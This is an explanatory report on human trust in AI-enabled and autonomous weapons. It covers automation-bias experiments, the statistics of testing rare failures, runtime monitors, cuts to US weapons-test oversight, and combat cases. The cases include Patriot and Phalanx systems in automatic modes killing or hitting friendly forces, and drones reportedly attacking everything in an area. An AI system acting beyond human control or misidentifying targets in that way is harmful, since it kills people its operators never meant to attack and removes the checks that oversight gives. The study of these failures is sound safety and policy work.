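An Australian experiment found no automation bias. In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 trainee officers in charge of a simulated remote weapon (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each officer watched 12 clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and decided each time whether to shoot. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the decisions.

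In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that participants made the right decision about 93% of the time when it was a rifle but only 29% of the time when it was a camera, even in the clearer footage. That would mean most of them shot the person with the camera, who was no threat. An accurate label could have prevented many of these mistakes, but there is no sign that it did.

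The researchers had warned participants that the labels might be wrong, which may have led them to disregard the labels entirely. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect. It is still a useful contrast to Holbrook's, because the trainees could watch a person move across the screen and relied on what they saw, while Holbrook's participants had only the memory of a brief glimpse. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that this explains their different results, but Horowitz and Kahn found a similar effect within a single experiment, where participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after the AI's advice in the harder rounds than in the easier ones.

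People may also accept a machine's facts but not its values. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military ethical decisions, found that participants often doubted whether a robot could understand right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None said they had followed the robot blindly. But people aren't always aware of what has influenced them, so these comments are weaker evidence than a record of changed decisions.

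### When a usually reliable machine fails

In 2007, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman had 18 people match enemy targets with friendly units in a simulated command post. The computer sometimes only organised the information and sometimes recommended a decision. Reliable help made people faster. The researchers tested two versions, one more reliable than the other. When the more reliable version made a mistake, accuracy fell more if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. When the less reliable version was wrong, both kinds of help reduced accuracy. The researchers advised designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to let users inspect the raw data.

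*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As machines took over more of a task, people did better in routine work and had a lower workload, but they understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. These problems were most likely to appear once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing actions. For weapons, that boundary lies between software that labels a vehicle as a tank and software that proposes attacking it. A system that proposes attacks for a human to approve is therefore already on the riskier side, even though a person still makes the final decision.

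This is an extrapolation, since the experiments did not involve killing anyone, and Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about complex systems apply here too. But an experiment with a simulated weapon gave a similar result. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), the computer either handled the whole attack or found the target and left the pilot to release the weapon. Pilots who kept the final decision responded faster on a monitoring task than those under full automation. Having something to decide may help people stay alert, which would favour requiring their approval over giving them only a veto.

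Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that air traffic controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with a reliable aid than without one. Their performance became significantly worse with an imperfect aid.

A more accurate machine doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who is used to seeing correct labels may stay just as relaxed when the drone moves from open fields to a town, where the software is much less accurate.

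Relying on a machine can also change how people judge after it is taken away. In the non-military experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images with help from a biased AI. They kept making the same kind of error after the researchers removed the AI, and extended it to ambiguous cases. A drone operator who returns to manual identification after months of faulty labels might do the same. Dobos and colleagues also discuss "moral deskilling", the worry that soldiers who leave ethical judgements to machines gradually lose the ability to make them. Their experiment did not follow anyone over time, so it can't show whether this happens.

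### The dispute over whether troops distrust drones

The best-known evidence of too little trust concerns remotely piloted aircraft. *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) describes a survey of about 450 American controllers and observers who call in or help direct air strikes from the ground. It distinguishes confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. In scenarios with a high risk to both aircrew and ground troops, 63% preferred an aircraft with a pilot on board. When the enemy was nearby and friendly fire was a serious danger, almost 90% did. Some controllers said in interviews that they would rather have one A-10 attack aircraft with a pilot inside than ten flown remotely.

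Two critics, one of them a former controller, argued that most controllers outside special operations had rarely worked with armed drones, and that their doubts would fade with experience (Askonas and Howard, 2018, *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*). The survey only weakly supports this. On average, respondents had used unmanned aircraft for 20% of the strikes they controlled. Those with more experience were slightly keener on drones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

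Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018), a group of officers who are mostly drone pilots, replied with combat records in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*. They report that during the fighting in Sirte, Libya, more than 70% of Reaper drone strikes were close enough to friendly forces to put them at significant risk, and some were within 25 metres. They also criticise the earlier study's sample because it included observers who aren't qualified to control strikes, and because respondents recommended other respondents, which tends to select people who think alike.

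The survey and the records are compatible. The records are good evidence that controllers were willing to use Reapers when friendly lives were at stake, but they don't show what the controllers would have preferred. A controller with an enemy 25 metres from friendly troops may choose a Reaper because its missile has a small warhead, and still wish there were a pilot overhead. Many of the strikes also took place after the survey ended in early 2015, so controllers may have been wary in 2014 and come to rely on drones during the campaign against Islamic State.

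Some of the wariness may also have been justified. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, accepted that drone pilots saw the battlefield as if through a soda straw, in sharp detail but without the surroundings, and argued that better drones could solve many such problems. But the whole dispute is about remotely controlled aircraft. A human pilot flies a Reaper and fires its missiles, so a controller's doubts about it are partly doubts about the pilot, and they provide little evidence about trust in software that chooses targets.

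### What officers and the public say about autonomy

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked senior officers at two US war colleges in October 2023 to rate their trust in hypothetical military AI systems with randomly generated descriptions. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those in which humans and machines shared control. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control. Combining full autonomy with strikes reduced trust further.

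Civilian deaths affected officers' trust much more than autonomy did. Moving from the lowest to the highest number of deaths in the survey cut trust by 0.31, more than three times the effect of moving from shared control to full autonomy. Officers may care more about what a weapon does than about who controls it. But officers in the survey knew how many civilians would die, information a commander lacks when launching a real weapon.

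Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, and they were not a representative sample of the US military. Lushenko later gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in university officer training. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly if those systems contributed a lot to the mission. If this difference persists as the cadets rise through the ranks, future commanders may need to be discouraged from trusting these systems too much, more than encouraged to trust them.

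In three survey experiments, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025, *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*) found that a weapon system's level of autonomy had little effect on Americans' trust in its reliability. As autonomy increased, people felt less interpersonal trust and blamed the drone's operator less when a mistake killed civilians. Some ethicists fear that operators who can share the blame with a machine will take less care. The experiments measured the public's attitudes, so they can't confirm that operators would behave this way.

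All these surveys record trust as an attitude, not how far people would rely on such a weapon in practice.

### What helps people to calibrate their trust?

Training probably helps most when it includes the machine's mistakes. In a 2008 laboratory experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, people who had seen a diagnostic aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. They were supervising a simulated life-support system, so applying the result to weapons is an extrapolation. A lecture that only warns about errors may make people distrust the machine even when it is right. This may have led the Australian trainees to ignore good labels along with bad ones.

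Information about reliability can also help if people know how to use it. Kahn and colleagues described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds with an extensively tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in testing. Among comparable members of the public, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

Such a description covers the adviser as a whole, but an operator needs to know how far to trust it in each case. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this in 2006 with 30 flight instructors, who flew a simulator with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall accuracy, while the other half also saw a continuously updated display of its confidence. The group with the display stalled less often because of ice and was more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. A similar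 display might help a drone operator, but only if the confidence it shows is accurate. A display showing 99% confidence that a tractor is a tank would make the operator's judgement worse.

Explaining an AI system's answers to its users has mixed results. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs prompt users to think critically and check the answer themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

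Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues point to an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures of this kind reduced overtrust. Their own results suggest this isn't enough when the identification is hard. Participants always committed to an answer before the robot spoke, but most still gave in when it disagreed, and they had no further evidence to consult. A drone operator who can replay the video, look through a second sensor or call troops nearby has a better chance of resolving the disagreement correctly.

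### How reliable are human approval and human veto?

Human approval is a safeguard, but its strength varies widely. Suppose a commander tolerates one wrong engagement in 10,000 proposed attacks, as in the earlier p(1 − c) model. If operators gave way to wrong proposals 58% of the time, like Holbrook's first group in disagreements, the software could be wrong in no more than about one proposal in 5,800. If they gave way 8.3% of the time, like the West Point cadets, the limit would be about one in 830. Neither figure is a forecast for a real crew, but the sevenfold range means that a ministry can't assume its operators will catch nine errors out of ten.

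Both figures also leave out cases in which the operator and the machine make the same mistake. In Holbrook's experiments, people almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed, and their confidence rose by about 16 points out of 100, even though the robot agreed at random. An operator who makes the same mistake as the software may therefore become more certain of it and less likely to find it.

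The evidence on human veto is thinner. In the experiments by Holbrook, Kahn, Dobos and their colleagues, the person made the final decision, and none of the machines would have fired if the person had done nothing. The case against relying on a veto therefore rests mostly on extrapolation from research on automation failures, in which people who have handed over more of a task notice less and recover worse. An operator with a veto must spot a rare error in time after a long period of watching the machine get things right, which people do badly. It is reasonable to treat a veto as a weaker safeguard than approval until experiments with weapon crews show otherwise.

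Armed forces could measure how often their own crews catch errors by planting wrong proposals among the right ones in exercises. If a crew stopped 90 of 100 planted errors, its true rate would probably be between about 83% and 94%, which means it could be missing as few as 6% of errors or as many as 17%. The exercise would also have to reproduce the video quality, time pressure and long uneventful hours of a real mission, since a crew that expects planted errors will look for them.

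## How can a vehicle be shown to deserve the trust its level demands?

Exercises with planted errors can show how many of a machine's mistakes its crew catches. Testers must also find out how many mistakes the machine makes, which is harder when mistakes are rare. A few hundred trials are enough to identify a drone that proposes a wrong target once in 50 attacks, but they can barely distinguish a drone that errs once in 1,000 attacks from one that errs once in 10,000. In the earlier model, that difference can decide whether a drone is fit to attack without a human check. Armed forces therefore need evidence beyond test results, and ways to limit the harm if that evidence is wrong.

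### Verification, validation and operational testing

Verification means checking that engineers have built what the specification describes. If a drone must break off within half a second of crossing a boundary, they can inspect the code, feed it false positions and time its response. Validation means checking that the drone meets its users' real needs. A drone that breaks off on time in every trial might still be unsuitable if its software allows only circular boundaries and the mission is in a narrow valley with villages on both sides.

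In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the weapon in realistic conditions against people who play the enemy. This tests the crew, the screens and the training along with the machine.

Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, treat verification and testing as a form of human control. They distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override the machine, from indirect control, which they define as the level of trust one can have in the machine's performance. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, which they studied, relies heavily on rigorous verification and realistic testing before anyone uses the weapon. It returns to direct control when a weapon can't complete an attack as its operator intended, requiring the weapon to stop or request further instructions.

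Some requirements are too vague to verify. Cools and Maathuis report that attempts to turn rules of engagement and the laws of war into software have mostly failed, and that no practical method can reproduce the judgement of whether an attack is proportionate. Testers can count how often software misclassifies a tractor as a tank, but they would need a panel of military lawyers to score its assessments of proportionality, and the lawyers might not agree with one another.

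### How many clean trials are enough?

Let f be the unknown chance that a weapon fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, so that one result does not affect the odds of the next, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. When that chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, and testers can rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

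(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of f, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so

f ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For software that proposes targets, each proposed attack is a trial and each wrong proposal is a failure. The table shows roughly how many trials testers need, including when the weapon fails once or twice.

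| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

A commander who tolerates one wrong engagement in 10,000 proposed attacks, and whose operator catches 90% of errors, needs software that has completed about 3,000 trials without an error. Without the operator, the software needs about 30,000. A test range that runs 20 trials every day would finish 3,000 in five months and 30,000 in just over four years.

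Even a weapon that errs only once in 50,000 attacks, a fifth of the allowed rate, has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. If it fails once, its testers would need about 17,000 more trials without a failure to show that it meets the requirement.

Testers can easily overcount trials. A team that films one tank for two minutes at 25 frames a second has 3,000 images but far fewer independent trials, because software that recognises the tank in one frame will almost certainly recognise it in the next.

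The rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A weapon with 300 clean trials may fail far less than once in 100 attacks, and engineers may have good reasons to think so, but the trials alone do not establish this.

### Simulated trials

A computer can run 30,000 simulated attacks overnight, including some that are too rare or dangerous to stage, such as a school bus pulling out beside a tank as the drone dives. Testers can repeat a scene and change only the fog to find out whether it causes an error. Even a crude simulator can expose a fault that engineers can then look for in the real weapon.

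A clean record in simulation is weaker evidence, because a simulation covers only the scenes, sensor faults and enemy behaviour that its programmers thought to include. Testers can stage some of the same scenes on a range and compare the results, but the rule of three applies to this comparison too. If the results match in all 300 paired trials, they could still differ in up to 1% of cases, which is ten times the error rate of 1 in 1,000 that the testers want to establish.

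Testers can also mix real and simulated parts. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that satellite engineers have borrowed from unmanned aircraft. The engineers begin with two simulated satellites, then bring in hardware on the ground and real spacecraft. Before two real satellites approach each other, the engineers test them 50 km apart while feeding their software data that puts them 1 km apart, so a mistake can't cause a collision. An armed drone could similarly fly over an empty range while its computer receives images of a crowded road. This would test the real engine, radio and flight controls, but not how well the real camera captures the road.

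### Why a clean record may not carry over

The rule of three applies only to conditions like those in the trials. A drone might pass 3,000 trials in summer without an error, then fly 5% of its missions over snow, where one in ten of the attacks it proposes is wrong. Even if only one in 1,000 is wrong everywhere else, its overall error rate is about 1 in 170. Separately testing every combination of four seasons, three kinds of terrain, and day or night would take 72,000 trials, 3,000 for each of the 24 combinations. Testers can run fewer trials by assuming that the software performs alike in similar conditions, but Cools and Maathuis warn that AI may struggle with tasks only slightly different from those it was trained for.

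An enemy can make rare errors more common by causing them deliberately. If an arrangement of objects fools the drone but occurs by chance in only one scene in 100,000, testers will probably never see it. An enemy who discovers it can recreate it every day. Testers can have a team look for such weaknesses, but the enemy has more time and can watch what works. Cools and Maathuis add that much software is insecure, often because its designers left security out of the specification, so an enemy may be able to attack the software as well as deceive the sensors.

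A software update can fix one fault and introduce another, so strictly speaking the count of clean trials restarts at zero after each update. A test range that runs 20 trials a day completes 140 between weekly updates. Even if all of them are clean, they rule out only error rates above about 2%. Engineers can also run old recordings through the new version in a few hours. This shows whether it still handles familiar scenes correctly, but may not reveal new mistakes in unfamiliar ones.

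Software that learns in service can change without any update. In its 2016 *Summer Study on Autonomy*, the Defense Science Board considered the Pentagon's existing test methods inadequate for software that learns and adapts. The simplest remedy is to freeze the software before testing and let it learn only between approved versions, but a drone that falls for a decoy will then keep falling for it at least until the next version is approved.

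Groups of vehicles are even harder to test. If each of ten drones can be in any of five states, such as searching, waiting or attacking, the group has nearly 10 million possible combinations of states. Two drones that work properly alone may fail together, for instance if each mistakes the other's explosion for enemy fire. A mission by 100 drones counts as only one trial of how the group behaves.

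### Limits that leave less to prove

A narrow operating envelope reduces both the danger and the testing needed. If commanders may use the drone only over open ground on summer days, testers must cover one combination of conditions instead of 24, and 3,000 trials may be enough instead of 72,000.

An independent runtime check is a separate program or circuit that monitors the main software during a mission and intervenes if that software breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars. While the rover drives, protective software checks its condition eight times a second and stops it if, for instance, it tilts too far. On an armed drone, a similar monitor could lock the warhead whenever the drone leaves its permitted area or exceeds its time limit.

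An independent monitor can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. To show by testing alone that a drone will strike outside its area no more than once in a million missions, testers would need 3 million trials without a failure. If the main software leaves the area at most once in 1,000 missions, and the monitor misses at most one in 1,000 of those departures, the combined rate is also one in a million. Testers can establish both figures with about 6,000 trials. The calculation fails if the software and the monitor share a weakness. For example, if both take their position from the same satellite signals, an enemy can defeat both by falsifying those signals.

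A monitor also needs something simple to measure. Position, time, height and the state of the radio link are suitable, but no equally simple measurement distinguishes an ambulance from an army lorry. Runtime checks are therefore better at preventing attacks in the wrong place or at the wrong time than attacks on the wrong object.

Self-deactivation limits the harm after a failure. A timer that permanently disarms the warhead after 40 minutes makes a crashed drone less dangerous to whoever finds it. Testers can run the timer thousands of times on a bench without flying a drone.

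The Defense Science Board's 2016 study argued that designers should establish a system's trustworthiness during design and also give people indicators that let them reassess it as operating conditions change. If a drone reports poor visibility or a lost navigation signal, for example, its commander can withdraw trust before an attack goes wrong.

### Gathering evidence in service

Armed forces can introduce a weapon in stages, giving it more authority as evidence accumulates. Hobbs and colleagues describe one approach in which the software chooses actions but does not carry them out, so operators can compare its choices with their own at little risk. NASA let AEGIS, software that chooses rocks for Mars rovers to study (unrelated to the Navy's missile defence system), do more and more of the planning before it acted alone. During European Space Agency trials in Chile's Atacama Desert, a team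 gave a rover increasingly complex tasks over several days as its software kept performing as expected.

The same approach could produce far more trials than a test range. If 200 drone crews each record ten of the software's proposals a day while people make all the decisions, they collect 30,000 in 15 days. The difficulty is finding out which proposals were right. If they are scored against the operator's own decisions, every error that the operator shares with the software counts as a success, so somebody has to check at least a sample against better evidence, such as reports from troops on the ground. The crews must also fly in the conditions where the software will later act alone.

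Detailed logs make these checks possible. They should record the sensor data, the target the software selected, its confidence score and what the operator did. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own log, so it has to send the important parts beforehand, which jamming may prevent. If nobody visits the site of the attack either, a wrong engagement may go undiscovered, so the true number may be higher than the known one.

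Incident reports are most useful if they include near misses. Software might wrongly propose an attack once in 10,000 missions but briefly lock on to a civilian vehicle and correct itself once in 300. After 3,000 missions, its users would probably have seen no wrong proposals and about ten near misses, enough for engineers to start looking for a cause. A draft US Senate bill would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

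### Readiness levels for trusted autonomy

Space agencies have tried to put these kinds of evidence in order. In 2022, Hobbs and colleagues published a scale from a working group of the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. The scale adapts NASA's technology readiness levels, which grade a device from an idea at level 1 to proven equipment at level 9. The group thought autonomy needed a second scale for trust because autonomy transfers authority from people to a machine.

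The readiness scale covers how well developers have tested the autonomy, how mature its role and surroundings are, how complete the software is, and how well operators can work with it. The trust scale records which people find the autonomy's performance acceptable and understandable.

| Level | Readiness: evidence that it works | Trust: who accepts and understands its performance |
|---|---|---|
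| 1 | Some risks considered, no code yet | The designer, who accepts the concept |
| 3 | Basic operation shown in simple simulations | A tester |
| 5 | Real-time operation with highly realistic inputs | An operator, in simulation |
| 7 | Tests of specific scenarios, in the final environment or a close imitation | An operator, in the operational environment |
| 8 | All formal tests passed, including stress tests | An operator, in varied conditions, including some known to cause errors |
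| 9 | Successful missions in several programmes | The whole community of operators, in the same range of conditions |

For weapons, the trust scale's most useful requirement is that people watch the system in conditions likely to make it fail. An operator who has seen only successful demonstrations cannot reach level 8 of trust.

The levels are less useful for deciding whether a weapon is reliable enough, because they specify no error rates or trial counts. A system could reach readiness level 9 after 20 successful missions, but 20 successes rule out only failure rates above about 14%. The trust levels measure whether people accept a machine, and people may accept one that does not deserve their trust. Some definitions are also unfinished. The software description for level 7 repeats the "early prototypes" of level 3, although level 6 already requires code that meets flight standards.

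*Trust or Bust*, the 2024 review by Cools and Maathuis, offers no comparable ladder. They screened 10,354 publications from 2013 to 2023 and analysed 45, many of which were position papers and few of which tested actual systems. They recommend continuous validation, with an emphasis on security, which suits software that keeps changing. But they do not specify how much evidence a ministry should require before allowing a particular level of autonomy.

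### Who checks the tests in the United States?

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. The office supervises operational tests of major weapons and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. Its independence matters because testers have to judge which results count. If a weapon fails once in 3,000 trials, they can rule out only error rates above about 1 in 630. If the manufacturer persuades them to exclude the failure because the test range caused it, the figure becomes 1 in 1,000.

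On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. He thought some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended the office's contractor support within seven days.

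The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results. The civilian posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The number of weapon programmes under the testing office's oversight fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. An August 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, published by Warren's office (2026), gives the starting number of civilian posts as 126, not 89. It also quotes the audit's findings that staff lost access to a central store of test data for about two months and that some had to oversee programmes outside their expertise. GAO concluded that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

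Oversight is especially thin for weapons on a fast-track route that skips some of the usual steps. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to do more.

The public can also see less of the office's work. DOT&E completed its latest report, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), in March, but by the end of July it had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. The Pentagon defends the cuts to the office as a way to save money (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

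The Pentagon has meanwhile expanded its written guidance, issuing a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024 and a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems during development in February 2025. But in December 2025 GAO found that the department's general test policies did not consistently follow leading practices such as involving testers early. Warren and Norcross write that by August 2026 the department had acted on none of GAO's 13 recommendations.

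In April 2026, the Pentagon proposed to cut the test office's account by two-thirds for the 2027 fiscal year, which began that October. The figures for 2025 to 2027 come from *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), published by the Department of War, the Defense Department's new name. A U.S. House subcommittee (2026) proposed slightly more.

| Fiscal year and stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2025, actual | $348.7 million |
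| 2026, enacted | $336.1 million |
| 2027, Pentagon request | $112.4 million |
| 2027, House subcommittee draft | $127.4 million |

The same request would raise total spending on military research, development and testing by 63%, from $210 billion to $344 billion. The office mainly supervises tests, so a smaller budget may not reduce the number of test flights, but it leaves fewer independent people to judge whether those flights were realistic. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is buying more weapons whose performance is hard to establish.

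Congress had resisted the cuts for 2026, giving the account about $18 million more than the White House requested and expressing concern about staffing, according to a news story carried by ArcaMax. For 2027, the House draft would restore only $15 million of the proposed $224 million cut. The full committee approved the spending bill 34 to 27 on 24 June (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026).

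The test office still had no final budget for 2027 in early December. The government was running on stopgap funding, which usually continues the previous year's rate of spending, and House appropriators had proposed extending it to 19 March 2027, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026). The separate defence policy bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was released on 8 December and provides no money. It does have sections on the test office's deputy directors, the availability of the office's annual reports, a repository for test and evaluation, and test corridors for small drones.

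## What has happened when weapons were allowed to choose targets?

Combat can expose faults that tests miss, but it rarely produces the careful counts that testers need. Missile defences with automatic modes have been in service for decades, and official inquiries have explained some of their worst mistakes. The record for armed vehicles that choose their own targets is much shorter, and most of it relies on claims by one manufacturer or one side in a war.

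| Case | Level in use | What a human did | Reported result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun on USS Jarrett, 1991 | 3, human veto | Left the gun in an automatic mode | Hit a friendly battleship | Strong |
| Patriot, 23 March 2003 | 2, human approval | Accepted the software's classification and fired | Killed two British airmen | Strong |
| Patriot, 2 April 2003 | 3, human veto | Readied the launchers without meaning to fire | Killed an American pilot | Strong |
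| Kargu-2 drones, Libya, 2020 | Disputed | Unknown | No specific deaths | Weak |
| Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut, 2024 | 4, full autonomy | Chose an area and launched them | Killed at least two Russian soldiers | Weak |
| Russia's V2U drone | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown | Weak |
| Molniya drone, Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | 4, within a place that humans chose | Chose a petrol station and launched it | Killed three civilians | Moderate |

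### Missile defences in automatic mode

Scharre and Horowitz point out that armed forces in at least 30 countries have or are developing defences that fire by themselves under human supervision, but that as of 2015 they had used them narrowly. The systems protect occupied bases and vehicles from missiles, rockets and aircraft, and do not target people. The crew is close enough to shut the system down by hand if the software malfunctions or an enemy hacks it. A South Korean sentry gun that targets people may be an exception, but sources disagree about whether it can fire without permission.

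Serious mistakes have happened when weapons were allowed to choose targets. In February 1991, Iraq fired missiles towards the battleship USS Missouri, which launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The frigate USS Jarrett, two or three miles away, had its Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun for shooting down missiles, in an automatic mode. The gun locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died. The Jarrett's crew could switch the gun off, but only after it had fired the first burst.

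The American Patriot system made deadlier mistakes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the criteria for that class were too broad. The Tornado's transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

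A human approved this engagement, and the crew had far more time than the ship's operator in the earlier example, who had less than eight seconds. But they lacked independent evidence. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so they could not easily compare the label on their screen with what other radars detected. The inquiry also criticised training that had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, a habit that laboratory studies of automation bias give reason to fear.

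On 2 April, Patriot radars showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, an officer ordered a battery to ready its launchers in case the threat was real. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The officer could in principle have stopped the launch, but did not realise that one was about to happen. The people in charge had lost track of which mode was active, like the Airbus crew who confused an angle with a speed.

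A Defense Science Board task force that reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 found that crews had operated the system largely automatically and that the Army had trained them to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks Patriot's designers expected. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. When enemies are so rare among friends, even a 99% accurate detector can be wrong about half the targets it flags as hostile. The task force wanted operators to have more control, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed faults in identifying friendly aircraft that had already shown up in many exercises.

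The task force judged that eight of Patriot's nine engagements against enemy missiles in the same campaign had succeeded and that the ninth probably had. Switching off the automatic mode entirely might therefore have saved the F/A-18's pilot but led to deaths elsewhere.

### The disputed attacks in Libya

In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied to Libya's government in Tripoli had pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander, in 2020. They used remotely piloted aircraft and what the panel called lethal autonomous weapons systems. The panel's example was the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that carries a small warhead. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator and had a "fire, forget and find" capability.

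The panel did not identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 had picked its own target, or attribute a particular death to one. Many news stories nevertheless presented the episode as the first time a machine had chosen to kill someone. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised the drone's autonomy, but its chief executive said in 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

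The two accounts are closer than they look, because a drone with last-mile targeting can also attack without a data connection after a human has chosen its target. But the word "find" suggests that the drone could also find its own targets, and STM had an obvious reason to deny this. Wreckage can't show which account is right, because the same drone can operate at different levels of autonomy depending on its settings. There is good evidence that a drone with some autonomy was in the war in Libya, but little evidence of how anyone used it.

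### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The claim about the Ukrainian test is more specific and has a named source. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* made it public on 10 June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, the source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said his company's quadcopters had a "Terminator Mode" in which they kill everything they see in a given area. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* adds that the drones had no video feed or other link to their users.

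If this is accurate, the drones were fully autonomous, but they were ordered to attack whatever was there, so their software didn't have to distinguish a soldier from a medic, or a soldier who was fighting from one who was surrendering. The test could show that the drones were able to find and hit people, but not that they were able to tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. That judgement rested entirely on the commander's belief that only enemy soldiers would be in the area.

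The evidence for the test is thin, coming from one man who sells drones, two years after the event. Most accounts place the test in Bakhmut, but Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it in Chasiv Yar, a contested town to the west, and in August still described the claim as unconfirmed. The number of deaths is also uncertain. Because the drones sent nothing back, the count must come from another observer, perhaps a reconnaissance drone or troops who later reached the field. A count of two dead also doesn't show how many of the ten drones found a target, hit a tree or attacked something nobody expected to be there.

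### Guidance onto a target or choice of a target

Both Ukraine and Russia use machine vision widely, but mostly to keep a drone on a target that an operator has already picked. Scharre and Horowitz distinguish this from selection by the machine. Some air-to-air missiles fly to a set point before switching on their sensors, so they have not locked on to an aircraft when the pilot fires. The pilot has still chosen the target if he launches the missile so that only the intended aircraft will be in view when the sensor switches on. A weapon that searches a wide area, or waits until a suitable target appears, selects the target itself. The United States had such a weapon in the 1980s, an anti-ship Tomahawk missile that could loiter in search of ships, and withdrew it in the 1990s.

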